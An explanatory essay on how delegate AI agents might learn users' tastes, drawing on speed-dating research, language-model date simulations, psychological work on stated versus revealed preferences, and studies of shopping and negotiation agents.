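Adding the students' characteristics to their impressions raised the share explained by only about three percentage points, and the gain was not statistically significant in any of the 16 comparisons. It should have been clearly larger if, for example, anxious people were especially drawn to dependable partners or adventurous people to exciting ones. The researchers also tested directly whether students were more interested in people who matched their ideals, and found no evidence that they were.

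In the study, the students' characteristics and first impressions together explained less than 10% of the variation in their interest at the last report, and almost none of the change in that interest over time. This suggests that more time doesn't make attraction easy to forecast. The study didn't test prediction before a meeting, because the students already knew the people they named. Those people also never filled in a questionnaire, so nobody could compare the two sides' answers.

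### What a first date adds

A relationship effect measured just after a date is useful to an agent only if it lasts, and it might just reflect a passing mood. If Tom makes Mara laugh in the last ten seconds, she may rate him higher on every question, and the model will count this as unique desire.

Baxter, Maxwell and colleagues (2022), in *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating and romantic interest*, tested this with three speed-dating studies covering 559 people and more than 6,600 dates. The participants came from colleges, a community sample and an event for men who date men. The researchers split each person's desire after a date into the three effects, then used more than 6,100 follow-up reports to track what happened over the next days and weeks.

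Many of the results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.5 means the odds of an outcome rise by half for each one-unit increase in the predictor, and a ratio of 1 means no association.

| Later outcome | Partner effect | Relationship effect | Actor effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacting the match | 1.92 | 1.56 | 1.05 |
| Spending time together or corresponding | 1.15 | 1.43 | 0.84 |
| Reporting romantic interest | 2.45 | 1.75 | 1.13 |

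General popularity better predicted whom people contacted and still desired, while unique desire better predicted whether two people spent time together or kept in touch. People were also somewhat more likely to contact a match who had uniquely desired them, and they gave lower ratings to matches who desired everyone.

A four-minute date can provide lasting information about how much one person likes another, but Joel and her colleagues found none in a 30-minute questionnaire. An agent could ask its user a few questions after each first date and learn something it could not have predicted beforehand, although it would still have to decide which dates were worth the user's time.

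Baxter and her colleagues did not establish where the unique desire comes from. They imagine a choosy woman, Sally, who is attracted to an unpopular man, Joe, perhaps because their first conversation goes especially well or because they both love Akira Kurosawa's films. A good enough questionnaire could have found the shared love of Kurosawa before they met, but it could not have recorded their conversation.

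### What language models can read in a date

The earlier studies described people only by their questionnaire scores. A language model can take what people say as input, so it might use information that the scores leave out.

Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, gave an early version of GPT-4 the transcripts of 964 speed-dates from the 2007 events. Its judgements correlated with various measures of the dates' success at .12 to .23. It predicted which pairs would exchange contact details about as well as human observers did, and its predictions added some information beyond the speed-daters' own predictions. Current models are far more capable, so these figures are out of date. The model also had a transcript of each date, though not the voices or faces, whereas an agent deciding whether to arrange a date has no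 transcript because the pair haven't met.

*Love First, Know Later* (Shang, Yan and Liu, 2025) proposes using language models to simulate a date before two people meet. The simulations used data from speed dates held at Columbia University between 2002 and 2004. One model turned each person's answers into a description of 300 to 500 words, a second played both people in conversation, and a third acted as an observer and rated how compatible they seemed.

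The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a pair who matched gets a higher score than a pair who did not. Guessing gives .50. The simulated dates scored .60, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored .61 using the same answers without any simulation. On these data, simulating the dates did not improve on predicting directly from the answers.

Shang and his colleagues also prove a theorem in favor of their approach. Let ε be the largest gap between the probability that a simulated person does something in a given situation and the probability that the real person does it. Let δ be a limit on how unpredictable people are at the few critical moments that, by assumption, decide a relationship. Then

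|predicted compatibility − true compatibility| ≤ Lε · ε + Lδ · δ

where Lε and Lδ are constants. As ε and δ shrink to zero, the predicted matches become the true stable ones, in which no two people would both prefer each other to the partners they have.

In effect, the theorem is that a simulation will show how two people get on if it behaves just as they would. Few would dispute this, but the theorem assumes that ε is close to zero, which is hard to achieve when the model has only a questionnaire. Suppose two women fill in identical forms, but one would adore Tom and the other would be bored by him. A simulation built from the form must be wrong about at least one of them, however good the language model is. Shang and colleagues suggest that feedback from users would drive the error down to zero, but they offer no experiment to show it. Letting δ go to zero also assumes that relationships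 don't depend on moments nobody could foresee.

Other work on simulated people reports better figures, but they are hard to interpret. *CogniPair* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made GPT-4o versions of 551 of the Columbia speed-daters and predicted matches with 77.8% accuracy. That figure means little without knowing how often pairs matched. If one date in six led to a match, always predicting "no match" would be right 83% of the time. The study also did not separate popularity from unique desire. *RELATE-Sim* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated conflicts and other turning points for 101 couples and predicted their outcomes two years later with 64.4% accuracy, compared with 48.5% from descriptions of the partners alone. But these were existing couples, and choosing among strangers is a different problem for an agent.

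Popularity is probably the easier part of attraction for a language model to predict. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), 34 models rated 12 fictional profiles and largely agreed on the order. A ranking that every model agrees on can estimate a partner effect, but if Mara's and Priya's agents both relied on it, they would recommend the same men.

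### Rehearsing a first conversation

The most careful test so far is *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers used a collection of video calls in which strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated how much they liked each other. They set aside the calls of 355 pairs (710 people) and built an AI "twin" of each person from a personality questionnaire, basic facts such as age, and excerpts from that person's other calls. Each pair of twins then held four simulated conversations, from which a language model estimated how much the two people would like each other.

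| Information used | Correlation with the pair's average liking |
|---|---|
| Both people's questionnaires | .242 |
| Simulated conversation | .277 |
| Real conversation, read by the same model | .321 |
| Questionnaires and ratings from past calls | .330 |
| All of these except the real conversation, combined by a trained formula | .378 |

The simulated conversation was nearly as informative as the real one, at least for a model that reads only text. When the researchers replaced the simulated conversation with one between a different pair, the correlation disappeared. The simulation also contained some information that the questionnaires and past ratings lacked. In an exploratory analysis, the trained formula beat the questionnaires and past ratings by .059, though the true gain could be close to zero. In the main test of the formula, which they had specified in advance, the researchers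 used other real calls to check whether the twin's answers about a call improved the predictions. The answers raised the correlation with each person's own rating from .204 to .260, but the true gain could be zero.

These results are better than the earlier ones, but they are not evidence that the twins predicted relationship effects. The researchers were predicting the average of two people's ratings, which is higher when both people are easy to please or easy to like. They had only one to three past ratings of each person, so their estimate of popularity was rough. The excerpts may only have improved that estimate, since a person who is warm and funny in three other calls will probably be warm and funny in the next.

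The twins correctly identified which of the two had liked the other more in only 53% to 54% of pairs, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Giving each twin its owner's past ratings of people raised accuracy to about 58%, roughly the same as predicting from those ratings alone. Ye and colleagues think they would need more past ratings to learn a person's taste as well as how generously that person rates.

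In a second round of tests, making the twins talk more like their owners lowered accuracy, partly because the altered twins kept repeating themselves. The researchers used a fairly small open model because the data could not leave their own computers, and a stronger model might do better. The study also measured liking between strangers on a video call, which may depend on different things than romantic desire does.

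### Unmeasured, or not there yet

Attempts to predict relationship effects may have failed because questionnaires leave out facts that would help predict who will like whom, such as how a person moves, sounds and tells a story. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin found that short videos of speed-daters gave viewers a more accurate impression of their personalities than photographs did, according to Scientific American's *Why Your Profile Picture Doesn't Reveal the True You*. The relevant facts may instead be in the questionnaires already, as many weak combinations that would take many thousands of people to detect.

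On the other reading, some of the facts don't exist until two people interact. Joel leans this way, and told Medical Xpress (2017) that when people meet, they have a shared experience that nobody can predict beforehand. For example, a joke that goes well makes both people relax, which leads to better jokes. If the first joke had failed, the same two people might have spent four minutes making small talk.

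Research on similarity is consistent with the second reading but doesn't prove it. Tidwell, Eastwick and Finkel compared speed-daters' actual similarity, measured by questionnaires before the event, with how similar they felt after each date. Only the feeling of similarity predicted romantic liking. That feeling may have come from the conversation, or people may have felt similar to someone because they already liked them.

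Larger studies could test the first reading, that the facts behind unique desire exist before two people meet. Researchers could collect data from tens of thousands of dates instead of one thousand, and add photographs, voice recordings, video and each person's ratings of many other people. If the first reading is right, predictions of unique desire should become better than chance and keep improving as the data grow. One clear success with new people at a new event would refute the claim that unique desire is wholly unpredictable. A failure would be weaker evidence, because the study might still have left out something that matters.

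To test the second reading, researchers could randomly give some pairs an opening topic that tends to go well and others a dull one. If the pairs given the better topic still liked each other more several weeks later, a chance event at the meeting would have created part of their relationship effect. The size of the difference would indicate how much such events matter.

The ideal experiment would repeat the same two people's first meeting many times, which only a simulation can do. In the study of AI twins, ratings from separate simulations of the same conversation agreed only moderately (.41, where 1 is perfect agreement). But that variation comes from a language model's random choice of words, and nobody knows whether human first meetings vary as much.

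Both readings may be partly right, and the balance between them affects what an agent should do. If the relevant facts exist before people meet but nobody has measured them, a longer interview or access to a user's old messages might eventually help, though the user would give up some privacy. If many of these facts arise only when people meet, an agent would do better to make first meetings short and easy to arrange. The second approach has more evidence for now, because a brief date has produced information about unique desire and no questionnaire has yet done so.

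## Why statements and choices differ, in dating and elsewhere

People can learn something about their tastes from a four-minute date that they could not have written on a form. Psychologists have offered at least five explanations for the gap between what people say they like and how they react. A delegate agent needs to determine which one applies to its user, because a better question will help only some users.

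### People often don't know what influenced them

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their own judgements. In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, perhaps because shoppers put off choosing until they have seen everything. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

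Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. The pairs also had no real difference in quality for shoppers to report. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, adds that knowing how you decided is different from knowing what caused you to decide that way. A shopper could correctly report comparing the weave of each pair without realizing that the order of comparison had determined the choice.

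People knew much more about their own choices in experiments by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between imaginary rental homes, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights with choice models, which are formulas that give the probability of each choice from the values a person places on the options. In the simplest kind, those values are weighted sums:

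value of a home = w₁ × size + w₂ × kitchen quality + … + w₉ × traffic

The reported and estimated weights correlated at .80 on average in one study of homes and .86 in another. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had expected about .44. In a third study, where people chose between movies and had to watch the trailer for one they had picked, the correlation was .57. Some participants had an easy task because they used only one attribute, but without them the correlations were still .75, .82 and .52.

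Participants could have inferred their weights afterwards from their own choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and offered the observer a bonus for guessing the weights accurately. The observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices.

The task made self-knowledge easy, though, because the researchers told participants at the start to notice how they chose, listed every attribute, and asked about the weights straight afterwards. The stockings and homes findings are compatible if people can report how they weighed listed attributes but often miss unlisted influences, which are most of the influences on a first date.

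### Forecasts from a calm state

A sign-up form asks people to predict their feelings in a situation they aren't in. Nisbett and Wilson give an example of people predicting their own behavior badly, from Latané and Darley's research on emergencies. The more people who overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure in the next room, the less likely any one of them is to help. But when Latané and Darley described these experiments to other people, those people uniformly predicted that the presence of others would not affect their own behavior.

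People can also be wrong about what will move them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read it without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no difference to the scene's emotional impact, but students who hadn't read it predicted that it would have increased the impact, and students who had read it thought it did. This suggests that both groups relied on a common-sense theory of what upsets readers.

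Neither experiment was about attraction, and neither compared the same person's predictions and reactions. Research on emotion comes closer to the dating case. *Implicit and Explicit Preferences for Physical Attractiveness in a Romantic Partner*, by Eastwick, Eagly and colleagues, cites studies in which men and women described their emotions in line with gender stereotypes when speaking about their feelings in general, but not when reporting what they felt at that moment. Similarly, the sex differences in the speed-dating study appeared in what people said mattered but not in how they reacted to their dates.

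### Whether an indirect measure does better

If people answer questionnaires from their beliefs and react to dates with their feelings, a test of spontaneous reactions should predict attraction better than a direct question. Eastwick and colleagues tried this in 2011. Words appeared one at a time on a screen, and students had one second to press the space bar or hold back. In one round, they had to press it for words about good looks, such as "gorgeous", and for things they liked, from a list that included opera and tequila. In the other round, they had to press it for words about good looks and for things they disliked. Someone who associates good looks with liking should find the first round easier, so the score was

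implicit preference = average response time in the "dislike" round − average response time in the "like" round

Students were roughly 30 milliseconds faster in the "like" round. Across five studies, the correlation between their scores and how much they said they valued looks averaged .00.

Students' stated preferences for attractiveness predicted their reactions to photographs, but only among men. Stated preferences did not predict reactions to people the students met, while scores on a measure of implicit preference did. At speed-dating events with 174 students, attractiveness had a slightly stronger effect on romantic interest among those with a strong implicit preference (.87) than among those with a weak one (.81). The difference was larger (.92 versus .62) when 71 other students each met one person who was working for the researchers.

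This evidence is thin. The speed-dating result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the other result only just passed it. When the researchers replaced each student's own rating of a date's looks with other people's ratings, the speed-dating effect held only for men. Neither effect was significant when they scored the test by accuracy instead of speed. The standardized speed-dating effect was only .03, about as small as the .04 that the 43-country study later found for stated ideals. No one appears to have directly replicated the work in the 15 years since. Developers therefore have little reason to give users a reaction-time test in place of questions.

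### The idea of a trait and the liking it produces

Ledgerwood et al. (2018) distinguish two things that "liking a trait" can mean. A summarized preference is someone's opinion of the trait as an idea, such as "I like intelligence in a partner". A functional preference is how much someone's liking actually rises with the trait across the people they encounter. For person i judging person j,

liking of i for j = aᵢ + fᵢ × (j's level of the trait) + error

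Here aᵢ is person i's starting level of liking, and the slope fᵢ is their functional preference. Their summarized preference is what they write on the questionnaire. In effect, the level metric in the partner studies tests whether people with higher summarized preferences also have steeper slopes.

Stated preferences predict choices, but only weakly. In the largest photograph study reviewed in *Summarized attribute preferences have unique antecedents and consequences* (da Silva Frost, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the correlation between them ranged from .02 to .38, depending on the trait. The paper's own studies found correlations of .18 for intelligence and .08 for confidence.

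Da Silva Frost and colleagues studied where summarized preferences come from by using an invented trait, Reditry. Their method came from *How do people translate their experiences into abstract attribute preferences?* (2019), which examines how people form opinions of new traits. Each face had a Reditry score, which was actually a measure of how babyfaced it was. In the first study, 94 people attracted to women rated their romantic interest in 24 women's faces and then said how much they liked Reditry in a partner.

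Half of the participants saw a more likeable set of faces. Liking rose with Reditry about equally in both groups, so their functional preferences were similar. But on a scale from −4 to 4, the group with the more likeable faces rated Reditry at 0.18, and the other group rated it at −0.89. A second study with men's faces found a smaller difference in the same direction. People seem to have attributed some of the faces' general appeal to the trait.

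An agent could record the same error. If Mara fills in her form after several enjoyable dates, she may rate sportiness higher than she would after several dull ones, even if the sporty men were no better company than the rest.

### What summarized preferences do predict

A summarized preference predicts liking poorly, but it can predict which situations people choose to enter. Da Silva Frost and colleagues described a dating website whose members were all in the top 30% for a trait, and asked participants how interested they were in joining. They also showed participants screenshots of two other websites, each with six photographs, and asked which one they would join. The faces on one site had more of the trait. The table shows how well each kind of preference predicted the answers, as correlations.

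| Trait | Kind of preference | Website described in words | Website sampled through photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reditry (570 people) | Summarized | .40 | .02 |
| | Functional | .07 | .09 |
| Intelligence (555 people) | Summarized | .32 | .12 |
| | Functional | .11 | .28 |
| Confidence (same 555) | Summarized | .31 | .15 |
| | Functional | .07 | .37 |

People's opinions of a trait predicted their interest in a website they had only read about. Once they could see some of the members, their functional preferences predicted their interest better than their opinions did, although the advantage for Reditry was too small to be sure of.

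All of these websites were imaginary, so nobody signed up for anything. The questions were also very similar, so someone who had just called intelligence desirable would probably express interest in a website for intelligent people a few minutes later. Likewise, the researchers measured functional preferences with photographs and then tested them on more photographs.

Some evidence comes from real behavior. Eastwick and colleagues describe a 2010 study of an online dating site by Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely. Men who said they preferred a partner of their own race strongly favored their own race when choosing whom to email, while men who stated no such preference did not. Women were equally likely to email men of their own race whether or not they had stated the preference.

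A delegate agent often has to choose from descriptions alone, such as when it picks a dating app, a singles event or a neighborhood to search for apartments. Mara's form can help it predict which of these she would agree to, so it wastes less of her time on proposals she will reject. Marie Lansley was also deciding from a description when she turned down a match from Known.

But agreeing to something is different from enjoying it. If Mara likes the idea of sporty men more than the sporty men she meets, she may gladly go to a running club but like the people there no better than those at a pottery class.

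### A trait can depend on the person who has it

A user may also be unable to say how much a trait matters because that depends on who has it. In *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a college instructor with a European accent recorded two interviews, one warm and friendly, the other cold and distant. People who saw the warm interview found his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one found them irritating. The second group believed that his looks and accent had made them dislike him, when their dislike had actually made those traits irritating. No single answer to "Do you like European accents?" would have been right for both interviews.

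The halo experiment shows that overall liking changes how people judge single traits. In 1946, Solomon Asch made the related point that a person's other traits can change what a trait means, and Eastwick and colleagues apply this to romance. Ambition in a generous man, for example, may be a different quality from ambition in a ruthless one.

In both cases, the trait has no fixed weight. Suppose each extra point of ambition raises Mara's liking for a warm man by 2 and lowers her liking for a cold man by 2. If half the men she meets are warm and half are cold, ambition has no effect on average, even though it affects her liking for each man. Her statement that she likes ambition may be accurate for the men she was picturing when she wrote it.

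### Some preferences form only on contact

Some users have no preference to report yet. Someone renting a first apartment may not know whether street noise will bother them, and there may be no answer until they have lived with it. Psychologists use the term "preference construction" for how people form preferences while learning about, comparing or trying options.

Economists usually assume that choices reveal what people already want. *Constructing Stable Preferences*, a paper on consumer choice, questions this assumption and examines how preferences become stable over time. Experienced consumers vary less in what they find acceptable than beginners, whose preferences are still unsettled.

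The Reditry studies come close to a direct test of whether people form new preferences. After rating two dozen faces, participants had an opinion of Reditry, a trait they had never heard of, and that opinion predicted their interest in a website promising partners high in the trait. But the trait was babyfacedness, which they had seen in people all their lives, so they may already have liked it. The studies therefore show people forming an opinion about a trait, but not whether the liking itself was new. A stronger test is hard to design because a newly formed preference looks much like a newly discovered one.

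### How far the dating result carries over

People describe their tastes in some products far more accurately than their tastes in partners. They did so in the breakfast-cereal study, and the weights people reported for rental homes were even more accurate. But the cereals were familiar brands, and the home-hunters described choices they had just made, so neither result shows how well people can predict their reactions to something new.

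Meta-analyses also suggest that romance is unusual. Eastwick and colleagues cite several in which scores on the Implicit Association Test, another reaction-time measure, correlated with people's direct answers at about .2 to .3 on average. In one of them, indirect and direct measures were more weakly correlated for relationships than for any other subject.

People also often say they would pay more for something than they do when the money is real. This can happen even if they know exactly which option they like best. Suppose a traveller says extra legroom is worth $60 but would really pay only $40. If the traveller exaggerates the value of every feature by the same proportion, an agent choosing among seats at the same price will still rank them correctly. But it will make mistakes when deciding whether to buy, such as paying $50 for the legroom.

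People also fail to do things they sincerely intend to do. A user who plans to exercise before work and stays in bed may have forgotten to set an alarm, or may have found the effort greater than expected. The agent could fix the first problem by setting the alarm, and only the second gives it any reason to doubt what the user said they wanted.

Three features of dating make stated preferences especially hard to use. The other person also chooses, so someone's dating history partly records who was willing to go out with them. Shopping receipts don't have this problem, although budget and stock still limit what people buy. Partners are also hard to judge before meeting them, whereas a listing can describe most of what matters about a hard drive. Finally, each choice of partner has large consequences, and most people have had at most a handful of serious relationships to learn from, while someone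 who buys lunch every day can learn from hundreds of mistakes.

Many important decisions share some of these features. In a job search, for example, the employer has to accept the applicant, a job is hard to judge from its advertisement, and most people change jobs only occasionally. The dating evidence therefore probably applies more to an agent that screens job offers than to one that reorders groceries.

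### Matching the remedy to the cause

Better-worded questions help a user who knows what they want but hasn't said it. The traveller who asked for the cheapest flight would have ruled out the long layover if the agent had mentioned it. The study of rental homes suggests that an agent should show the user the attributes, let them make some choices, and then ask what mattered. A user whose liking for a trait depends on a potential partner's other traits will find whole profiles easier to judge than a list of adjectives.

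More careful questions won't correct a user who is sincerely mistaken. If Mara wrongly believes she likes sporty men, she will say so however the agent phrases the question. Records of her choices, and of how she felt after each date, could reveal the error. Such records can also help when a calm user is bad at predicting what they will want later, provided the records come from the situation itself. How someone chose while hungry, nervous or attracted to the person across the table may be more informative than what they predicted that morning.

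Choices have hidden causes too. An agent that learned from the stocking shoppers would conclude that they liked things on the right. Before treating a pattern as a preference, it should check whether the pattern holds when the order or mix of options changes.

A user who has not yet formed a preference needs experience to form one. If asked to choose, the user may give an answer, but it could depend on the options available that day. An agent can arrange a short trial first, for example by booking a week in a neighborhood before the user signs a lease there. Researchers have also begun to test agents that help people form preferences through conversation.

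Telling these users apart is difficult. Speed-daters gave fairly similar ratings a month apart, but those ratings still failed to predict whom they liked, so a steady answer doesn't prove self-knowledge. Whether a user's choices are consistent is a more useful sign. If Mara's choices are consistent but contradict her form, she is probably mistaken about herself. If they follow no pattern, she may have no settled preference, or the agent may be recording the wrong things about the men. A few varied dates would help in either case, especially if the agent asked her afterwards what she had noticed.

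## Learning from what users say in advance

A new user has no record of choices, so a delegate agent usually has to start from a paragraph of instructions or a sign-up form. The dating research suggests that what users write will be incomplete and partly wrong. The harm depends on how the agent turns those words into a choice.

### From an instruction to a choice

Suppose Mara is moving house and tells her agent that she has a cat and wants a cheap, bright apartment near work. The agent first sorts her words into strict requirements and weights. The cat gives it a strict requirement, that the building allows pets. Price, commute and light become attributes, each with a weight for how much it matters to her. The agent then scores every apartment that allows pets and picks the highest:

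score(x) = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + wₙaₙ(x)

Here aₖ(x) is how good apartment x is on attribute k, and wₖ is the weight of that attribute. Morris and colleagues used the same kind of sum to describe how people choose rental homes. They estimated the weights from people's choices, but this agent has to get them from a sentence from the user.

Weights allow trade-offs, so a low enough rent can make up for a long commute in an apartment's score. But if the user has a cat, no rent is low enough to make up for a landlord who won't accept it.

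In an invented example, Mara forgot to mention that she sleeps badly when there is traffic outside. The agent rates two apartments from 0 to 10 on each attribute.

| | Weight | Apartment A | Apartment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.5 | 8 | 7 |
| Commute | 0.3 | 7 | 6 |
| Light | 0.2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Score from her instruction** | | **7.3** | **6.9** |
| Quiet (not mentioned) | 0.2 | 3 | 9 |
| **Score with quiet included** | | **7.9** | **8.7** |

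The agent rents A, but Mara would have been better off in B. This is true even if quiet matters only a little to her. A leads by only 0.4 and B is six points quieter, so any weight on quiet above about 0.07 reverses the choice.

A language model can read the instruction and the listings and choose without writing out this formula. The formula is still a useful standard, because an agent that trades one attribute against another should respond to how much the listings differ on each.

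### Turning job tastes into numbers

In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) recruited 781 workers on Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay, to find out how much a short description can convey. The workers wrote this description as advice for a friend who would pick tasks on their behalf. They then ranked 50 tasks, which paid $10 to $20 an hour and ranged from puzzles to political surveys, and earned a bonus if their description fitted their ranking. Finally, they each applied for one task, knowing that only one applicant per task would get it.

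A language model used each description to give every task a value between 0 and 1. The worker's own top-ranked task got a 1, and the task that the model judged the worst fit got a 0. For each of the others, the model considered a gamble with probability p of getting the best task and 1 − p of getting the worst. It estimated the p at which the worker would be indifferent between the gamble and getting the task for certain. That probability is the task's value:

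u(task) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A task worth 0.7 is therefore as good as a 70% chance of the favorite. These values show how much someone prefers one task to another, which a ranking does not.

The workers' rankings were a poor standard for judging the model. Fully sorting 50 randomly ordered tasks takes about 39 moves, but the average final ranking was only about 19 moves from the starting order. Most workers had sorted their favorites and left the middle of the list alone. MBA students did much the same when they ranked 31 companies for a semester-long project. The model's order matched the workers' rankings better than chance, and the match was closer for workers who put more effort into sorting.

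Rusak and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They simulated markets of 50 people competing for the 50 tasks and allocated the tasks in three ways:

- The Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism used the model's values. Everyone gets an equal budget of artificial money and spends it on chances of getting particular tasks.
- Random serial dictatorship used the workers' own rankings. People take turns in a random order, and each takes the best task left on their list.
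- The application game used the single applications.

Two days later, 704 workers returned, saw the task that each of the three methods had given them, and picked the one they liked most without knowing which method it came from. When the people in a market had different tastes, about 45% picked the task from the application game, about 35% the one from random serial dictatorship, and roughly a fifth the model-based one. When many people wanted the same tasks, the application game's share fell to about 30% and the model-based share rose substantially.

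Under heavy competition, the most popular tasks came from random serial dictatorship, which used people's own rankings, so Rusak and colleagues go too far in concluding that people prefer the model-based matches in those markets. The comparison also changed both the source of the preferences and the allocation method, so it can't show how accurate the model's values were. Running random serial dictatorship on the model's rankings as well would have separated the two effects. The study does show that a paragraph from the user contains usable information about 50 options, and writing it takes far less effort than sorting them.

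### How strongly agents react to one sentence

Many users will write much less than a paragraph. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied how shopping agents react to a single sentence about the user. The agents compared two similar products on a mock shopping site and put the better one in the cart. The researchers varied the order of the products, added labels such as "best seller", and in some trials matched the ratings and prices.

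In the first test, 17 models chose between pairs of products with no information about the user. For 14 of them, having the higher customer rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by more than 30 percentage points. When 30 people chose between the same pairs, the effect was 5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Six of the models then received short profiles, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user highly values recommendations from experts." When the profile said that the user valued expert recommendations, the agents almost always chose the recommended product, and price and ratings mostly stopped affecting their choices. They largely ignored the recommendation when the profile said that the user distrusted experts. The profiles about price and ratings had similarly extreme effects, and Cherep and colleagues compare the profiles to switches.

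In terms of the formula, these agents gave nearly all the weight to whatever the user had mentioned. They also responded little to the size of a difference. Once one product was clearly cheaper, a further price cut barely changed their choices, although it should matter to an agent trading price against quality.

Some of this reaction is reasonable. The sentence was all the agents knew about the user, and a person shopping for a stranger on a tight budget might also buy the cheaper of two similar products. Cherep and colleagues didn't give the profiles to human shoppers, so there is no human baseline. They also tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may weigh a remark more sensibly. But *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) describes a milder version of this pattern in web agents. Broad values led the agents to explore and reflect, while concrete preferences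 made them quicker and narrower. A user who mentions money in passing may therefore get an agent that considers little besides price.

### The same goal in different words

Two users who want the same thing can get different results because they write different instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), had each participant write one set of instructions for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling one. Participants could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. Without a deal, the seller would get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer would pay $22,000, so the agents were dividing a gain of $4,000. Participants all had the same goal, because they earned more if their agents won more of that gain.

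Outcomes still varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Participants' measured traits, such as personality and demographics, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no access to them. The text of the instructions explained 63%. Imas and colleagues call the ability to write instructions that serve one's goals "machine fluency" and expect it to become a new source of inequality. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions*, adds that bad prompts set strict limits such as a maximum price, while good ones described a strategy and the overall goal. Using a different AI model made little difference.

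*Project Deal* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggests the opposite. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents based on the interviews then traded the employees' real belongings without consulting them again, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given. Buyers who had asked for it paid no less, though a stronger model did get better prices.

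The two results may be compatible. An employee who told Claude to "negotiate hard" gave it much less guidance than a participant who had refined a strategy over several practice rounds. A study of 69 people could also be too small to detect a modest effect. Neither study is mainly about learning tastes, since the car negotiators all wanted money and differed in how well they told an agent to get it. Users who also differ in what they want have more to explain, which gives them more chances to explain it badly.

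### What goes wrong between the words and the choice

The most common problem is probably that users leave out relevant facts. One participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. His agent had judged his taste very well, but he hadn't told it about his snowboard, probably because he didn't think to.

In *EComAgentBench* (2026), a test of shopping agents, seven models averaged 52% accuracy when the user's request left at most one requirement implicit, and 27% when it left three or more. Long lists of criteria were much less of a problem. The models did slightly better on tasks with 11 or more criteria (43%) than on those with eight or nine (35%).

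Agents can also take words too literally. Shahidi and colleagues quote a Prolific worker who never does tasks that take more than 30 minutes. An agent that applied this rule exactly would reject a 31-minute task at double the usual pay, which the worker might have wanted. A worker in the study by Rusak and colleagues also wanted to avoid long tasks, however good the pay looked, and explained that they lose focus and don't finish. That explanation makes it clear that higher pay can't make up for a task's length. Users can help an agent tell strict requirements from strong preferences by explaining their rules.

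When an instruction leaves something out, the agent fills the gap with its own defaults. When Cherep and colleagues tested agents without a profile, most gave ratings far more weight than people did. One small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, nearly always bought whichever product it saw first. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models also prefer some sources of information to others, sometimes so strongly that the content makes no difference. Telling a model to ignore the source often didn't remove the preference.

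These defaults are hard for users to notice because the agent may present its choice as theirs. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models systematically fail to recognize when a user's stated preferences don't settle what to do. Vague answers can cause the same problem. In a shopping conversation from *Beyond expert users* (2026), a user was "open" about sleeves and color, and the model left both unspecified and proposed to start searching. It had in effect given sleeves and color no weight, but the user may have meant that they would know what they liked when they saw it.

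Some users write what sounds good. One Project Deal participant told Claude that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler" among coworkers. This was probably sincere, since a good reputation at work is worth more than a few dollars saved on a secondhand lamp. But following the same instruction at a car dealership would be expensive. A job seeker might similarly write that a company's mission matters more than salary because that seems respectable, and then get offers that don't cover the rent. None of these studies measured how often people give agents such answers. Rusak and colleagues paid a bonus for accurate descriptions, which would have discouraged such answers, but ordinary users get no such bonus.

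### What an agent reveals as it shops

A detailed description from the user helps an agent choose, but it can also help the seller. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested whether a seller could use a conversation with a buyer's agent to work out the most the buyer would spend.

An agent shopped for wireless headphones in a conversation of up to four rounds with a seller's agent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, played both roles. In one condition, the buyer's agent was given a description of its user but no budget. The researchers wrote six descriptions and assigned each a willingness to pay, from $50 for a graduate student with little money to $500 for a serious audiophile. In the other condition, the agent was given one of the same six amounts as a budget, with no description, and was strictly told to keep the budget secret. Another instance of the model then read each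 of the 720 conversations and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

Alavi and Nozari summarized the results with a line:

estimate = b₀ + b₁ × assigned willingness to pay

A slope b₁ of 1 means the estimate rises by a dollar for every extra dollar the buyer would pay, and a slope of 0 means the conversation reveals nothing about that amount. The slope was 1.00 and the average error was $48 when the agent had a description, compared with 0.21 and $92 when it had a secret budget.

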